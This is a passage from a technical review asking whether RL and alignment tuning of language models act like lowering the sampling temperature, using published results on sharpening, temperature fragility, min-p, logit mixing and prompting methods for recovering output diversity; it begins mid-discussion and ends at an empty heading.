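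Talwar and colleagues trained models to approach the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.4 per cent on MATH500 when sampled at a low temperature and 78.4 per cent after this training. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 35.1 to 41.0 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini gained about two points on MATH500 and lost slightly on science, while the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the power distribution plus an unknown constant, so a falling loss shows that a model is getting closer to that distribution but not how close it is.

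After mild sharpening with a power of 1.5, the instruction-tuned Qwen model also solved more problems in a large number of attempts than it did before training. Higher pass@k after reinforcement learning therefore does not prove that a model has gained a new ability, since sharpening can also make rare solutions common enough to appear.

### Training for probability instead of correctness

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used the same reinforcement-learning set-up with different objectives. One rewarded only correct answers. Two others used no information about correctness: one rewarded solutions for being probable under the original model, and the other aimed at a power distribution. A fourth combined a power distribution with a reward for correctness, as in the tempered-and-tilted formula. All the original models were instruction-tuned. These are the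 results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, including two ways of sharpening it without training:

| accuracy (%) | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| original model, ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| original model, power sampling | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| original model, beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 |
| trained for probability, stopped early | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| trained for probability, end of training | 19.6 | 10.4 |
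| trained for correctness, end of training | 66.9 | 27.2 |

Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step, did better than training for correctness on MATH500, and power sampling did better than it on Minerva. Sharpening without training could therefore match reinforcement learning on these benchmarks. But training the model to write probable solutions eventually ruined it.

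The training reward kept rising during the collapse, so poor optimisation was not the cause. Every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the most probable texts tend to be short. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.11 and one of 200 tokens about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Training for probability therefore teaches the model to stop early. When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of short texts by counting a fixed number of tokens in every text, final accuracy on MATH500 was 60.0 per cent instead of 19.6.

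Sharpening did worse on harder problems. When the researchers tested a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on the math competitions AIME and HMMT, power sampling and beam search were less accurate than ordinary sampling. Training for probability helped if they stopped it early enough, but training for correctness was consistently better and raised pass@k as well as accuracy. Adding mild sharpening to the reward for correctness sometimes gave a small further gain.

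The higher pass@k contrasts with the crossings that Yue and colleagues found. Different starting models, training problems and lengths of training could all contribute to the difference, so reinforcement learning often leads to lost answers, but not always. Sharpening can also raise pass@k, so the stronger evidence against the temperature explanation is that no form of sharpening matched the accuracy of training for correctness on the hardest problems.

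### Replacing one token in twenty-five

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that training changes a model's choices rather than just its confidence. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no supervised tuning. The base model solved 71.1 per cent of MATH500 at T = 0.6 and 71.8 per cent at T = 0, while the trained model solved 84.4 per cent at T = 0.6. If training were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature, the base model would reach 84.4 per cent at some temperature between 0 and 0.6. That is very unlikely, because its accuracy is about 71 per cent at both ends of the range.

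Zhang, Lu and colleagues' power sampler reached only 73.5 per cent, recovering 18 per cent of the gain from training, far less than Karan and Du reported. One reason is that they compared it with the base model at T = 0.6, which may already provide much of the benefit of a lower temperature. Their models also wrote longer solutions. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and the share of solutions without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. Given the doubts about these samplers, the exact power distribution might do better or worse.

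The main experiment combined the two models as they wrote. At each step, a program compared their most likely next tokens. Where these were the same, the base model sampled a token as usual. Where they differed, the program used the trained model's top token. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
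| base model | 10.0 |
| base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| the same, with the base model's top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7 |
| trained model's top token wherever the two models differ | 18.4 |
| trained model | 19.3 |

The replacements recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35 per cent.

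The third row is the most relevant to temperature because using the base model's own top token is the same as lowering its temperature to zero at those positions. This added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, compared with 5.2 points for the trained model's tokens. Most of the later gain therefore came from choosing different tokens, which changing the temperature cannot do.

An AIME problem about counting pairs of whole numbers illustrates how one token can matter. The solutions form two families of 51 and 67 pairs, but one pair belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model never gave this answer in 16 attempts, while the trained model gave it 15 times and a combination of the two models gave it 10 times. One of the combination's solutions first added the families to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, and a lower temperature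 would have made that token more likely. The trained model instead supplied "Wait", and the base model then wrote most of the check for overlap.

The word "Wait" is not enough by itself, since inserting it by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. An early replacement also changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that changing a few choices is enough to produce most of the gain, but it does not show that the trained model differs from its base only at those positions.

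Combining the models also preserved more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. Changing the trained model's temperature from 0.6 reduced the share it solved to 58.3 per cent at 0.4 and 59.1 per cent at 0.8. Mixing complete solutions, 92 per cent from the trained model and the rest from the base model, did not reproduce the advantage either, with 61.5 per cent of problems solved.

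## Sampling aligned models at high temperature

If tuning were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature, an aligned model would stay coherent at higher temperatures than its base model. If tuning halved the effective temperature, for example, the aligned model would become incoherent at twice the temperature at which the base model does. Models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning do stay fairly accurate at high temperatures. But in Janus's 2022 trials, text-davinci-002 kept giving its stock answer at T = 1.4 and wrote nonsense at T = 1.9, so at least one aligned model became incoherent before it became varied.

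### Heating a confident prediction

Suppose an aligned model gives one next token, its favourite, a probability of 0.99. Ten sensible alternatives share 0.009, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001. Each alternative then has a probability of 0.0009 and each nonsense token 2 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose also that the base model gives the same favourite 0.50, the alternatives 0.49 and the nonsense tokens 0.01 in total. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives these shares, in per cent:

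| T | aligned: favourite | aligned: alternatives | aligned: nonsense | base: favourite | base: alternatives | base: nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 95.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 37.4 | 53.9 | 8.7 |
| 1.4 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 13.0 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 31.7 |
| 1.6 | 52.6 | 6.6 | 40.8 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 84.5 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 88.4 |

The probability of the aligned model's alternatives peaks at just under 7 per cent near T = 1.6, when the probability of nonsense is already about 40 per cent. It cannot rise much higher because nonsense tokens outnumber the alternatives 5,000 to 1, and raising the temperature moves the distribution towards equal probability for every token. At T = 1, the base model gives the same alternatives 49 per cent and nonsense only 1 per cent, and the aligned model does not come close to that at any temperature.

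The example shows that raising the temperature adds little variety for the coherence lost. It does not show that aligned models break down at lower temperatures than base models. Here the base model becomes incoherent at a lower temperature than the aligned model, because its nonsense tokens have ten times the probability at T = 1. If their combined probability at T = 1 were also only 0.001, it would rise to 26 per cent at T = 1.6, compared with 41 per cent for the aligned model.

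The nonsense tokens together overtake the favourite at a temperature of

T* = log(p_favourite / p_nonsense) / log N

where p_nonsense is the probability of a single nonsense token at T = 1 and N is the number of such tokens. For the aligned model this is 17.7 / 10.8, or about 1.64. Sharpening a model by a power k multiplies the numerator by k and so raises T* by the same factor. This is why a sharpened copy would tolerate more heat than its base.

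The aligned model in the table is not a sharpened copy of the base model. Matching the aligned model's odds of the favourite against an alternative would require raising the base model's odds to a power of about 3. That much sharpening would reduce the nonsense tokens' total probability to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, instead of 0.001, and sampling the sharpened model at about T = 3 would restore the base model's distribution. The poor exchange therefore arises only if tuning suppresses sensible alternatives without suppressing nonsense far more strongly.

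### Small errors over a long answer

Even a low rate of nonsense tokens can ruin a long answer. If each token has an independent probability ε of being nonsense, an answer of n tokens contains none with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 500 tokens, this probability is 95 per cent when ε is 0.01 per cent, 61 per cent when ε is 0.1 per cent and 0.7 per cent when ε is 1 per cent.

A small rise in temperature can therefore turn mostly clean answers into mostly broken ones. In the example, going from T = 1 to T = 1.2 raises the aligned model's error rate from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. If every position had these error rates, the share of clean 500-token answers would drop from 61 per cent to about one in 11,000. Real models must have much lighter tails at most positions, or four in ten of their answers would contain nonsense at T = 1. But whatever the error rate, doubling the length of an answer squares its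 chance of being clean.

### How much accuracy tuned models lose

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen instruction-tuned models with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature. On MMLU-Pro, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Five of the models illustrate the range:

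| MMLU-Pro | accuracy at T = 0.7 (%) | at T = 1 | at T = 1.3 | answers cut off at the length limit, T = 0.7 (%) | at T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 11 | 86 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 | 29 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 26 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 10 | 12 |

Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same base model but were tuned differently. They were about equally accurate at T = 0.7 and at T = 1, but by T = 1.3 Hermes had lost 19 points and Llama 38. With so few questions, these losses are uncertain by about 10 points either way. Because the models share a base, a difference this large still suggests that tuning is a cause. If tuning were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature, this difference would require Hermes's tuning to have sharpened the base model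 more than Llama's did. La Rosa did not test the base model, so it is unclear whether either kind of tuning made it more or less fragile.

Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that never reached a conclusion. In the six fragile models, the share of answers that hit the length limit or could not be graded rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of completed but wrong answers fell or stayed flat. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, labelled a sample of answers without knowing which model or temperature had produced them. It judged all eight of Llama's cut-off answers at T = 1.3 to be degenerate, and all eight at T = 0.7 to be coherent reasoning that had hit the length limit.

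At T = 1.3, Llama completed only 19 of 150 MMLU-Pro answers in the requested form, and 79 per cent of those were right, the same as at T = 0 on the same questions. Hermes completed 86, but only 48 per cent were right, compared with 64 per cent at T = 0. The higher temperature thus seems to have made Hermes choose worse answers as well as write incoherently, although for both models the completed answers may not be typical.

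Models that held up at T = 1.3 also failed at higher temperatures. La Rosa tested two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, up to T = 2, along with the fragile Llama-3.1-8B:

| accuracy (%) | T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 | T = 1.5 | T = 1.7 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 77 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 93 | 89 | 69 | 23 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 92 | 89 | 77 | 49 | 8 |
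| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 48 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 65 | 57 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 63 | 60 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

Each model failed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro, where answers were about twice as long. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the two tests also differ in difficulty and format.

These figures limit how much tuning could have sharpened the models if it were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature. If the tuned Llama-3.1-8B were equivalent to its base model at an effective temperature of 0.6, its output at T = 1.3 would match the base model's at T = 0.78. Base models usually write coherently at that setting, but the tuned model produced mostly noise. So for Llama, an exact match is plausible only if the effective temperature is close to 1, which would mean that tuning hardly sharpened it. The figures for Qwen and Gemma allow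 for stronger sharpening, but by T = 2 these models had also lost nearly all coherence.

Larger models also differ from one another. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports GSM8K scores for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-30B, both instruction-tuned, at six temperatures from 1 to 10. Both runs used a cut-off that removes many unlikely tokens. At the second-highest temperature, Llama scored 20.8 per cent and Qwen 84.7 per cent. Both scored close to zero at T = 10.

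High temperatures can still be useful when a program can pick out the correct answers. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B had 256 attempts at each question in Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe others believe. It solved the most questions at temperatures between 1.35 and 1.5, although at T = 1.5 a single attempt was right only 6.6 per cent of the time. That success rate is too low for someone who wants several usable stories rather than one right answer among hundreds.

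### Temperature sweeps of DPO and PPO

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues made an early comparison of preference-tuned models at several temperatures. They trained the same supervised model, based on GPT-J, with DPO and, separately, with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 compared them with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time at T = 0. PPO's won 57 per cent at T = 0, its best setting, but at high temperatures PPO could do as badly as the original GPT-J. In a separate test, human judges preferred PPO's summaries at T = 1 to its summaries at T = 0 only 17 per cent of the time.

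If training only sharpened a model, the trained model would be less sensitive to temperature than the model it started from. PPO's steep decline is hard to reconcile with strong sharpening, while DPO's greater stability is compatible with it.

Later results do not support a general contrast between DPO and PPO. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the summarisation task with a smaller model, Pythia 1B. As they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.25, DPO's win rates improved, as in 2023, but PPO's got worse. They suggest PPO's decline was probably because they had trained it at T = 1, but they did not test this.

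The two experiments also used different baselines. Rafailov and colleagues compared each model with a fixed set of human summaries, while Xu and colleagues compared the tuned models with one another at each temperature. PPO's win rate may have fallen in the later experiment only because the other models gained more from the lower temperature.

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) found that temperature affected DPO and PPO equally in dialogue. Between T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, DPO's win rate fell from 64.9 to 61.2 per cent and PPO's from 67.7 to 64.0, a loss of 3.7 points each. The sensitivity that Rafailov and colleagues observed may therefore be specific to their PPO model. None of these three sweeps goes above T = 1, so they provide no evidence about breakdown at high temperatures.

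### Base and aligned models above T = 1

There is little evidence from comparisons of paired base and aligned models on whether the aligned models lose coherence at lower temperatures. Sorensen and colleagues sampled from such pairs at temperatures up to T = 10, and Sumita and colleagues up to T = 2, but both reported trade-offs between quality and variety rather than the temperature at which each model failed. *Intent Factored Generation* reports breakdown temperatures for base and tuned Qwen models, but only as marks on a plot.

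*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a re-examination of the min-p sampling method, provides the most suitable data. It tested nine models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on GSM8K, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. To find the best sampling method, it compared the highest score that each method reached. Plotting accuracy against temperature for each base model and its tuned version would answer the question for school mathematics, but the paper's analysis does not include that comparison.

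According to La Rosa, Grover (2026) concluded that instruction tuning was the main factor that made models more robust to temperature. However, the most robust models in that study scored only 11 to 30 per cent on its synthetic tasks, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Base models also break down as the temperature rises. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the tiny base model Pythia-70M changed from sensible to random output at about T = 0.5 on one prompt and near T = 1 on many others. Model size may matter little, since *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) describes Qwen2.5 models of different sizes changing from meaningful text to nonsense at the same temperature. Neither result shows whether tuning raises or lowers the breakdown temperature.

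### What might make aligned models fragile

The best-supported part of the explanation is that unlikely tokens cause the damage. La Rosa kept the temperature at 1.3 but removed the least likely tokens before each draw. For every fragile model and task tested this way, the best cut-off rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, averaged over several compressed versions of the model, rose from 7 to 49 per cent. Cut-off rules are not a complete remedy, because some of them let many unlikely tokens through when the distribution is flattened, as Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) illustrate in *p-less Sampling*. La Rosa's experiment also does not explain why some models have more harmful tails than others.

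One proposed reason is that training at T = 1 gives a model little information about tokens it almost never produces. In supervised training, each step changes the logits in proportion to 1 − p for the token in the training text and −p for every other token, where p is the token's current probability. Reinforcement learning applies the same rule with the sampled token in place of the training token, and scales the change by how much better or worse than expected the answer was. In the example, the logit of a base-model alternative with a probability of 0.049 changes about 245,000 times as much as that of a nonsense token with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

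Suppose training always reinforces the favourite token and changes the logits at that one position independently. By the time the alternatives have fallen from 49 to 0.9 per cent, the nonsense tokens have fallen from 1 to about 0.03 per cent. That is far more than the 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ that sharpening would leave. Ordinary training can therefore produce a tail like the one in the example without ever making nonsense more likely.

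Real networks do not adjust each logit separately, and what a model learns in one context affects others. Li and colleagues found that tuned models gave fewer tokens a probability above 10⁻⁸ on their own output, which suggests that tuning lowers the tail there, though perhaps not as far as sharpening would. To test the proposed cause, researchers could train copies of one model at several sampling temperatures and compare how they respond when sampled at higher temperatures. None of these studies did this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

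A second possible cause is uneven sharpening. Suppose tuning raises the probabilities to the power 3 at one position in ten and changes nothing elsewhere. Sampling at T = 3 would restore the base model's probabilities at the sharpened positions, but the other nine-tenths of the answer would be nonsense because it would come from the base model at T = 3. The aligned model could then break down at almost the same temperature as its base while remaining much less varied.

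Researchers have measured this unevenness. *Sparse but Critical* found almost no change at most positions after reinforcement learning, and Yang and colleagues found that tuning narrowed answers most at the start. *Control the Temperature* attributes math errors at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. But no one has yet shown that models with more uneven sharpening lose coherence sooner or regain less variety as temperature rises.

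Finally, one bad token may make the rest of an answer incoherent. La Rosa prints two degenerate answers from Llama-3.1-8B that begin with sensible reasoning but turn into unrelated words partway through and continue that way until the length limit. If errors were independent and occurred at a low, constant rate, odd words would be scattered through otherwise readable text. The two answers therefore suggest that one error makes later ones more likely, at least in this model.

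However, text can change suddenly from sense to nonsense without derailment. The 2024 study of phase transitions found that a large number of unlikely words was enough to cause a similar change in a basic program that drew words according to their overall frequency and ignored the words before them.

Models can also regain their certainty after bad text, as in Yang and colleagues' test with random tokens. At high temperatures, a model may sample new errors before it can recover. Researchers could test this by inserting one nonsense token into answers at several temperatures and comparing how often base and aligned models return to the subject.

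## Recovering diversity at decoding time

If alignment tuning only lowered the temperature, the aligned model's probabilities would be enough to recover the base model's variety. Raising the temperature alone often produces nonsense before it restores variety, but decoding software can remove the unlikely tokens that cause it. Other methods use the base model or change the prompt to add information that the aligned model's next-token probabilities may lack. Comparing these methods tests version 4 of the claim, that raising the temperature restores variety, and helps locate any variety it doesn't restore.

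### Cutting off the tail after heating

The simplest way to recover diversity is to raise the temperature and then discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, such as 0.9. Top-p works poorly at very high temperatures. If nonsense tokens together have 41 per cent of the probability, about a third of the tokens drawn with a threshold of 0.9 will still be nonsense.

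Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which sets the cut-off relative to the most likely token:

1. Divide the logits by the temperature and compute the probabilities.
2. Find the highest probability, p_max.
3. Remove every token with a probability below p_base × p_max, where p_base is usually between 0.05 and 0.1.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token.

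One example in the min-p paper is a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At T = 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent, "sunlight" 1.3 and "water" 0.1. At T = 3, the probabilities are 34.4, 8.1 and 3.4 per cent, and other tokens share more than half of the total. With a p_base of 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of the top token's probability, or 3.44 per cent. Only "light" and "sunlight" remain, and their probabilities are rescaled to 80.9 and 19.1 per cent. In another example, a fantasy story, the top token has only 11.9 per cent at T = 3, so the cut-off drops to 1.2 per cent and many more continuations remain.

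Heating raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T, so min-p applied after heating keeps a token if its original probability was at least p_base^T times that of the top token. In the earlier example, the aligned model gives its top token 99 per cent and ten sensible alternatives 0.9 per cent in total. Plain heating never gives those alternatives more than 7 per cent, compared with 49 per cent in the base model. Adding min-p, with p_base = 0.05 and T = 3, removes all the nonsense and restores the 49 per cent. Plain heating can therefore fail to recover the missing variety even when the aligned model's probabilities still contain all of it. But min-p works here only because every sensible token is far more likely than any nonsense token.

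### Whether min-p works in practice

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| accuracy (%) | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

With min-p, accuracy declined much more slowly, but at T = 1.5 it was only about half its value at T = 0.7. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6 per cent at T = 3, while plain temperature sampling scored 0.9 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so min-p mainly kept the model producing answers that a program could grade.

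They also asked people to rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. Fifty-four people passed the attention checks. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better than top-p on both. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, disputes this. The original analysis left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data, though the min-p paper's table later included them. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give high diversity. Only one of the 12 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with min-p's stories rated higher in quality than plain sampling's at T = 3. In a second study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p led only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings.

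Schaeffer and colleagues tested each sampler with the same number of settings in their temperature sweep on GSM8K. Min-p's best score was about level with the others', though with a different prompt format it did better in two of 12 models. This is good evidence that min-p does not raise a model's best accuracy. It is weaker evidence about variety, because a model tends to be most accurate at low temperatures, where the cut-off rules hardly differ. In Nguyen and colleagues' own plot of accuracy against the diversity of correct answers, min-p gave better combinations of the two than top-p, but for only one model.

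The diversity ratings of the stories are the most relevant to version 4. With min-p at its higher-diversity setting, they were 7.74 at T = 1, 7.96 at T = 2 and 7.66 at T = 3, with standard errors of about 0.2. The stories remained readable, but readers did not find those sampled at higher temperatures clearly more varied. Each rating depends on only three stories, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that removing nonsense does not guarantee recovering different ideas.

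### Heating only some positions

Another approach keeps the temperature low wherever a random choice could ruin the answer. *Control the Temperature* introduces selective sampling, which switches between choosing the most likely token and sampling at a high temperature as the model writes. A small classifier, trained on a small set of problems with checkable solutions, estimates the risk that a random draw at the current position will lead to a wrong final answer. On mathematics problems, selective sampling gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature at every position, even at high temperatures.

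The success of selective sampling does not clearly count against the temperature explanation, even though a uniform change of temperature should need only a uniform correction. A base model would probably also make fewer mistakes if it avoided random draws at critical positions. To learn about tuning, researchers would have to compare how much selective sampling helps a base model and its aligned version. The classifier also uses information about which answers are correct, which the model's probabilities alone do not supply.

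### Mixing in the base model's predictions

Decoding software can also run two models at once and combine their predictions. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) does this to find the best strength for the KL penalty without training a new model for each value. The penalised optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). Multiplying the reward term by a number λ gives

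π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)^λ

The aligned model's probability divided by the reference model's is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so no reward model is needed:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(y)^λ

For each next token, the software adds the reference model's logits, weighted by 1 − λ, to the aligned model's logits, weighted by λ. Setting λ to 0 therefore gives the reference model, and 1 gives the aligned model. Values in between weaken the reward, and values above 1 strengthen it. For whole texts, this only approximates a change in reward strength, because each step has its own normalising constant.

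Heating also flattens the differences in probability that come from the reference model, while mixing preserves them. In the earlier example, training changed the probabilities of three texts from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. Mixing with λ = 0.5 gives 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08, which keeps the original ratio of 1.67 between the first two. Heating to T = 2 gives 0.50, 0.39 and 0.12, which lowers that ratio to 1.29. Mixing with λ = 0 restores the reference distribution exactly, which no temperature can do.

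The reference model in this method has already been through supervised tuning, so mixing cannot restore variety lost at that stage. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) notes that mixing also roughly doubles decoding time and memory, and instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture.

Logit mixing could also test version 2, the exact match. If the aligned model's logits were the base model's divided by τ, any mixture of the two would be the base model at some other temperature. So if a mixture gave better quality than either model could reach at the same diversity by changing its temperature, tuning must have done more than rescale logits. Sumita and colleagues' merged models, which combine layers instead of logits, passed a similar test in most settings.

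*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* introduces BACo, which chooses between the base and aligned models at each token instead of averaging them. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the method is meant to combine the base model's diversity with the aligned model's quality and do better than either alone. BACo's long stories varied much more in plot turning points and emotional intensity than the aligned model's, at comparable quality. Most readers care more about these differences in the course of a story than about differences in wording.

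As a control, the researchers paired the aligned Llama 3 8B with another aligned model, Llama 3.2 11B, using the same rule for choosing between models. On NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers, this pair did significantly worse than the pair of base and aligned Llama 3 8B. The gain therefore came from including a base model rather than from combining any two models.

Still, BACo could succeed if alignment tuning were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature. Choosing between the two models would then be the same as switching between two temperatures, and selective sampling shows that this can beat a single temperature. The missing control would use only the aligned model and raise its temperature wherever BACo would use the base model. If BACo beat this control, the base model would be contributing something that raising the aligned model's temperature could not.

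### Asking differently

Changing the prompt can increase variety without a second model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who attributed part of mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, proposed Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of a single joke, and can then draw one from the list. Even if the model gives the most typical response to this request, that response is a list of different jokes rather than one familiar joke. For creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting.

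A model writing a list can see the earlier jokes and avoid repeating them. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G2*, use the same information but change the probabilities directly. At each step, one model produces three sets of logits:

- z, from the user's original prompt
- z⁺, from a prompt that includes earlier answers and asks for something different
- z⁻, from a prompt that includes earlier answers and asks for something similar

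G2 samples from softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), which favours tokens that suit a new answer better than a repeated one. It sets α to a fixed strength when the entropy of the next-token distribution is at least 0.1, and to zero otherwise, so sampling is unchanged where the model is nearly certain, for example halfway through a word. To keep the prompts short, G2 includes only a few earlier answers, chosen to be as different from one another as possible.

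Ruan and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt in NoveltyBench. In the table, "distinct" is the average number of groups of equivalent answers, and quality is the average score from a reward model.

| | Llama 3 8B: distinct | Llama 3 8B: quality | Qwen2.5 7B: distinct | Qwen2.5 7B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 4.02 | 7.97 | 3.60 | 7.50 |
| T = 1.3 | 4.63 | 7.69 | 4.60 | 7.03 |
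| T = 1.5 with top-p | 5.17 | 7.61 | 4.84 | 6.99 |
| T = 1.5 with min-p | 5.25 | 7.61 | 4.82 | 6.99 |
| prompt that includes earlier answers | 6.58 | 4.73 | 6.29 | 4.03 |
| G2 | 5.80 | 7.79 | 5.46 | 7.21 |

In both models, G2 gave more distinct answers than any higher-temperature setting and lost less quality. None of those settings used temperature sampling alone, because even the runs at T = 1.3 drew only from the 50 most likely tokens. Simply adding the earlier answers to the prompt gave the most distinct answers but ruined their quality. G2 took at most 1.31 times as long as ordinary sampling when its three prompts ran in parallel.

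Ruan and colleagues also tested whether G2's diversity comes from likely or unlikely texts. In German-to-English translation, G2's mildest setting scored 25.3 for diversity, compared with 25.4 for sampling at T = 1.5. The average log-probability per token was −0.72 for G2 and −0.86 at T = 1.5, and G2's translations were also slightly better. The aligned model therefore assigned fairly high probability to a varied set of translations, and raising the temperature reached the same diversity only by using less likely ones.

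However, G2 works differently from temperature. Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently, so a model that prefers one answer will repeat it. G2 takes earlier answers into account, so it can produce ten different ones even if the model's preferences on a first attempt are unchanged. That is enough for a writer who wants ten story ideas, but a researcher simulating survey respondents needs each answer to occur at a realistic rate, which avoiding repeats does not ensure.

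Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, increased variety without any reference to earlier answers. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. To make a model reason in Hebrew, for example, they began its reasoning with a Hebrew translation of "Okay, the user is asking", then started the final answer with an instruction to use English. They sampled 15 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts at T = 0.6 and measured the share that were distinct:

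| distinct answers (%) | English | average of 14 other languages | best single language | a different language each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 46.5 |

Average quality fell by only one or two points out of 100. The further a language's internal representations were from those of English, the more variety it gave, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 across models. In Qwen3-8B, mixing languages at T = 1 gave about as many distinct answers as English did at T = 2.

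They also measured the spread of the models' answers to World Values Survey questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-8B, the spread was 40.0 with English reasoning at T = 0.6 and 39.0 at T = 1, compared with 59.0 with mixed languages and 52.7 when the model was asked directly for novel answers. For Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers gave a larger spread than mixing languages (53.4 against 50.4).

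These results show that a few words of context can bring out many good answers that aligned models rarely give to an ordinary prompt at the same temperature, so tuning cannot have erased those answers. But neither Xu and Zhang nor Ruan and colleagues compared the aligned models with their base models, so it is unclear how much of the base models' variety the prompts restored. Changing the prompt would probably make a base model more varied too, so the success of prompting is compatible with every version of the temperature explanation. Prompting still gives users a practical alternative when raising the temperature fails.

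### Why heating adds so little coverage

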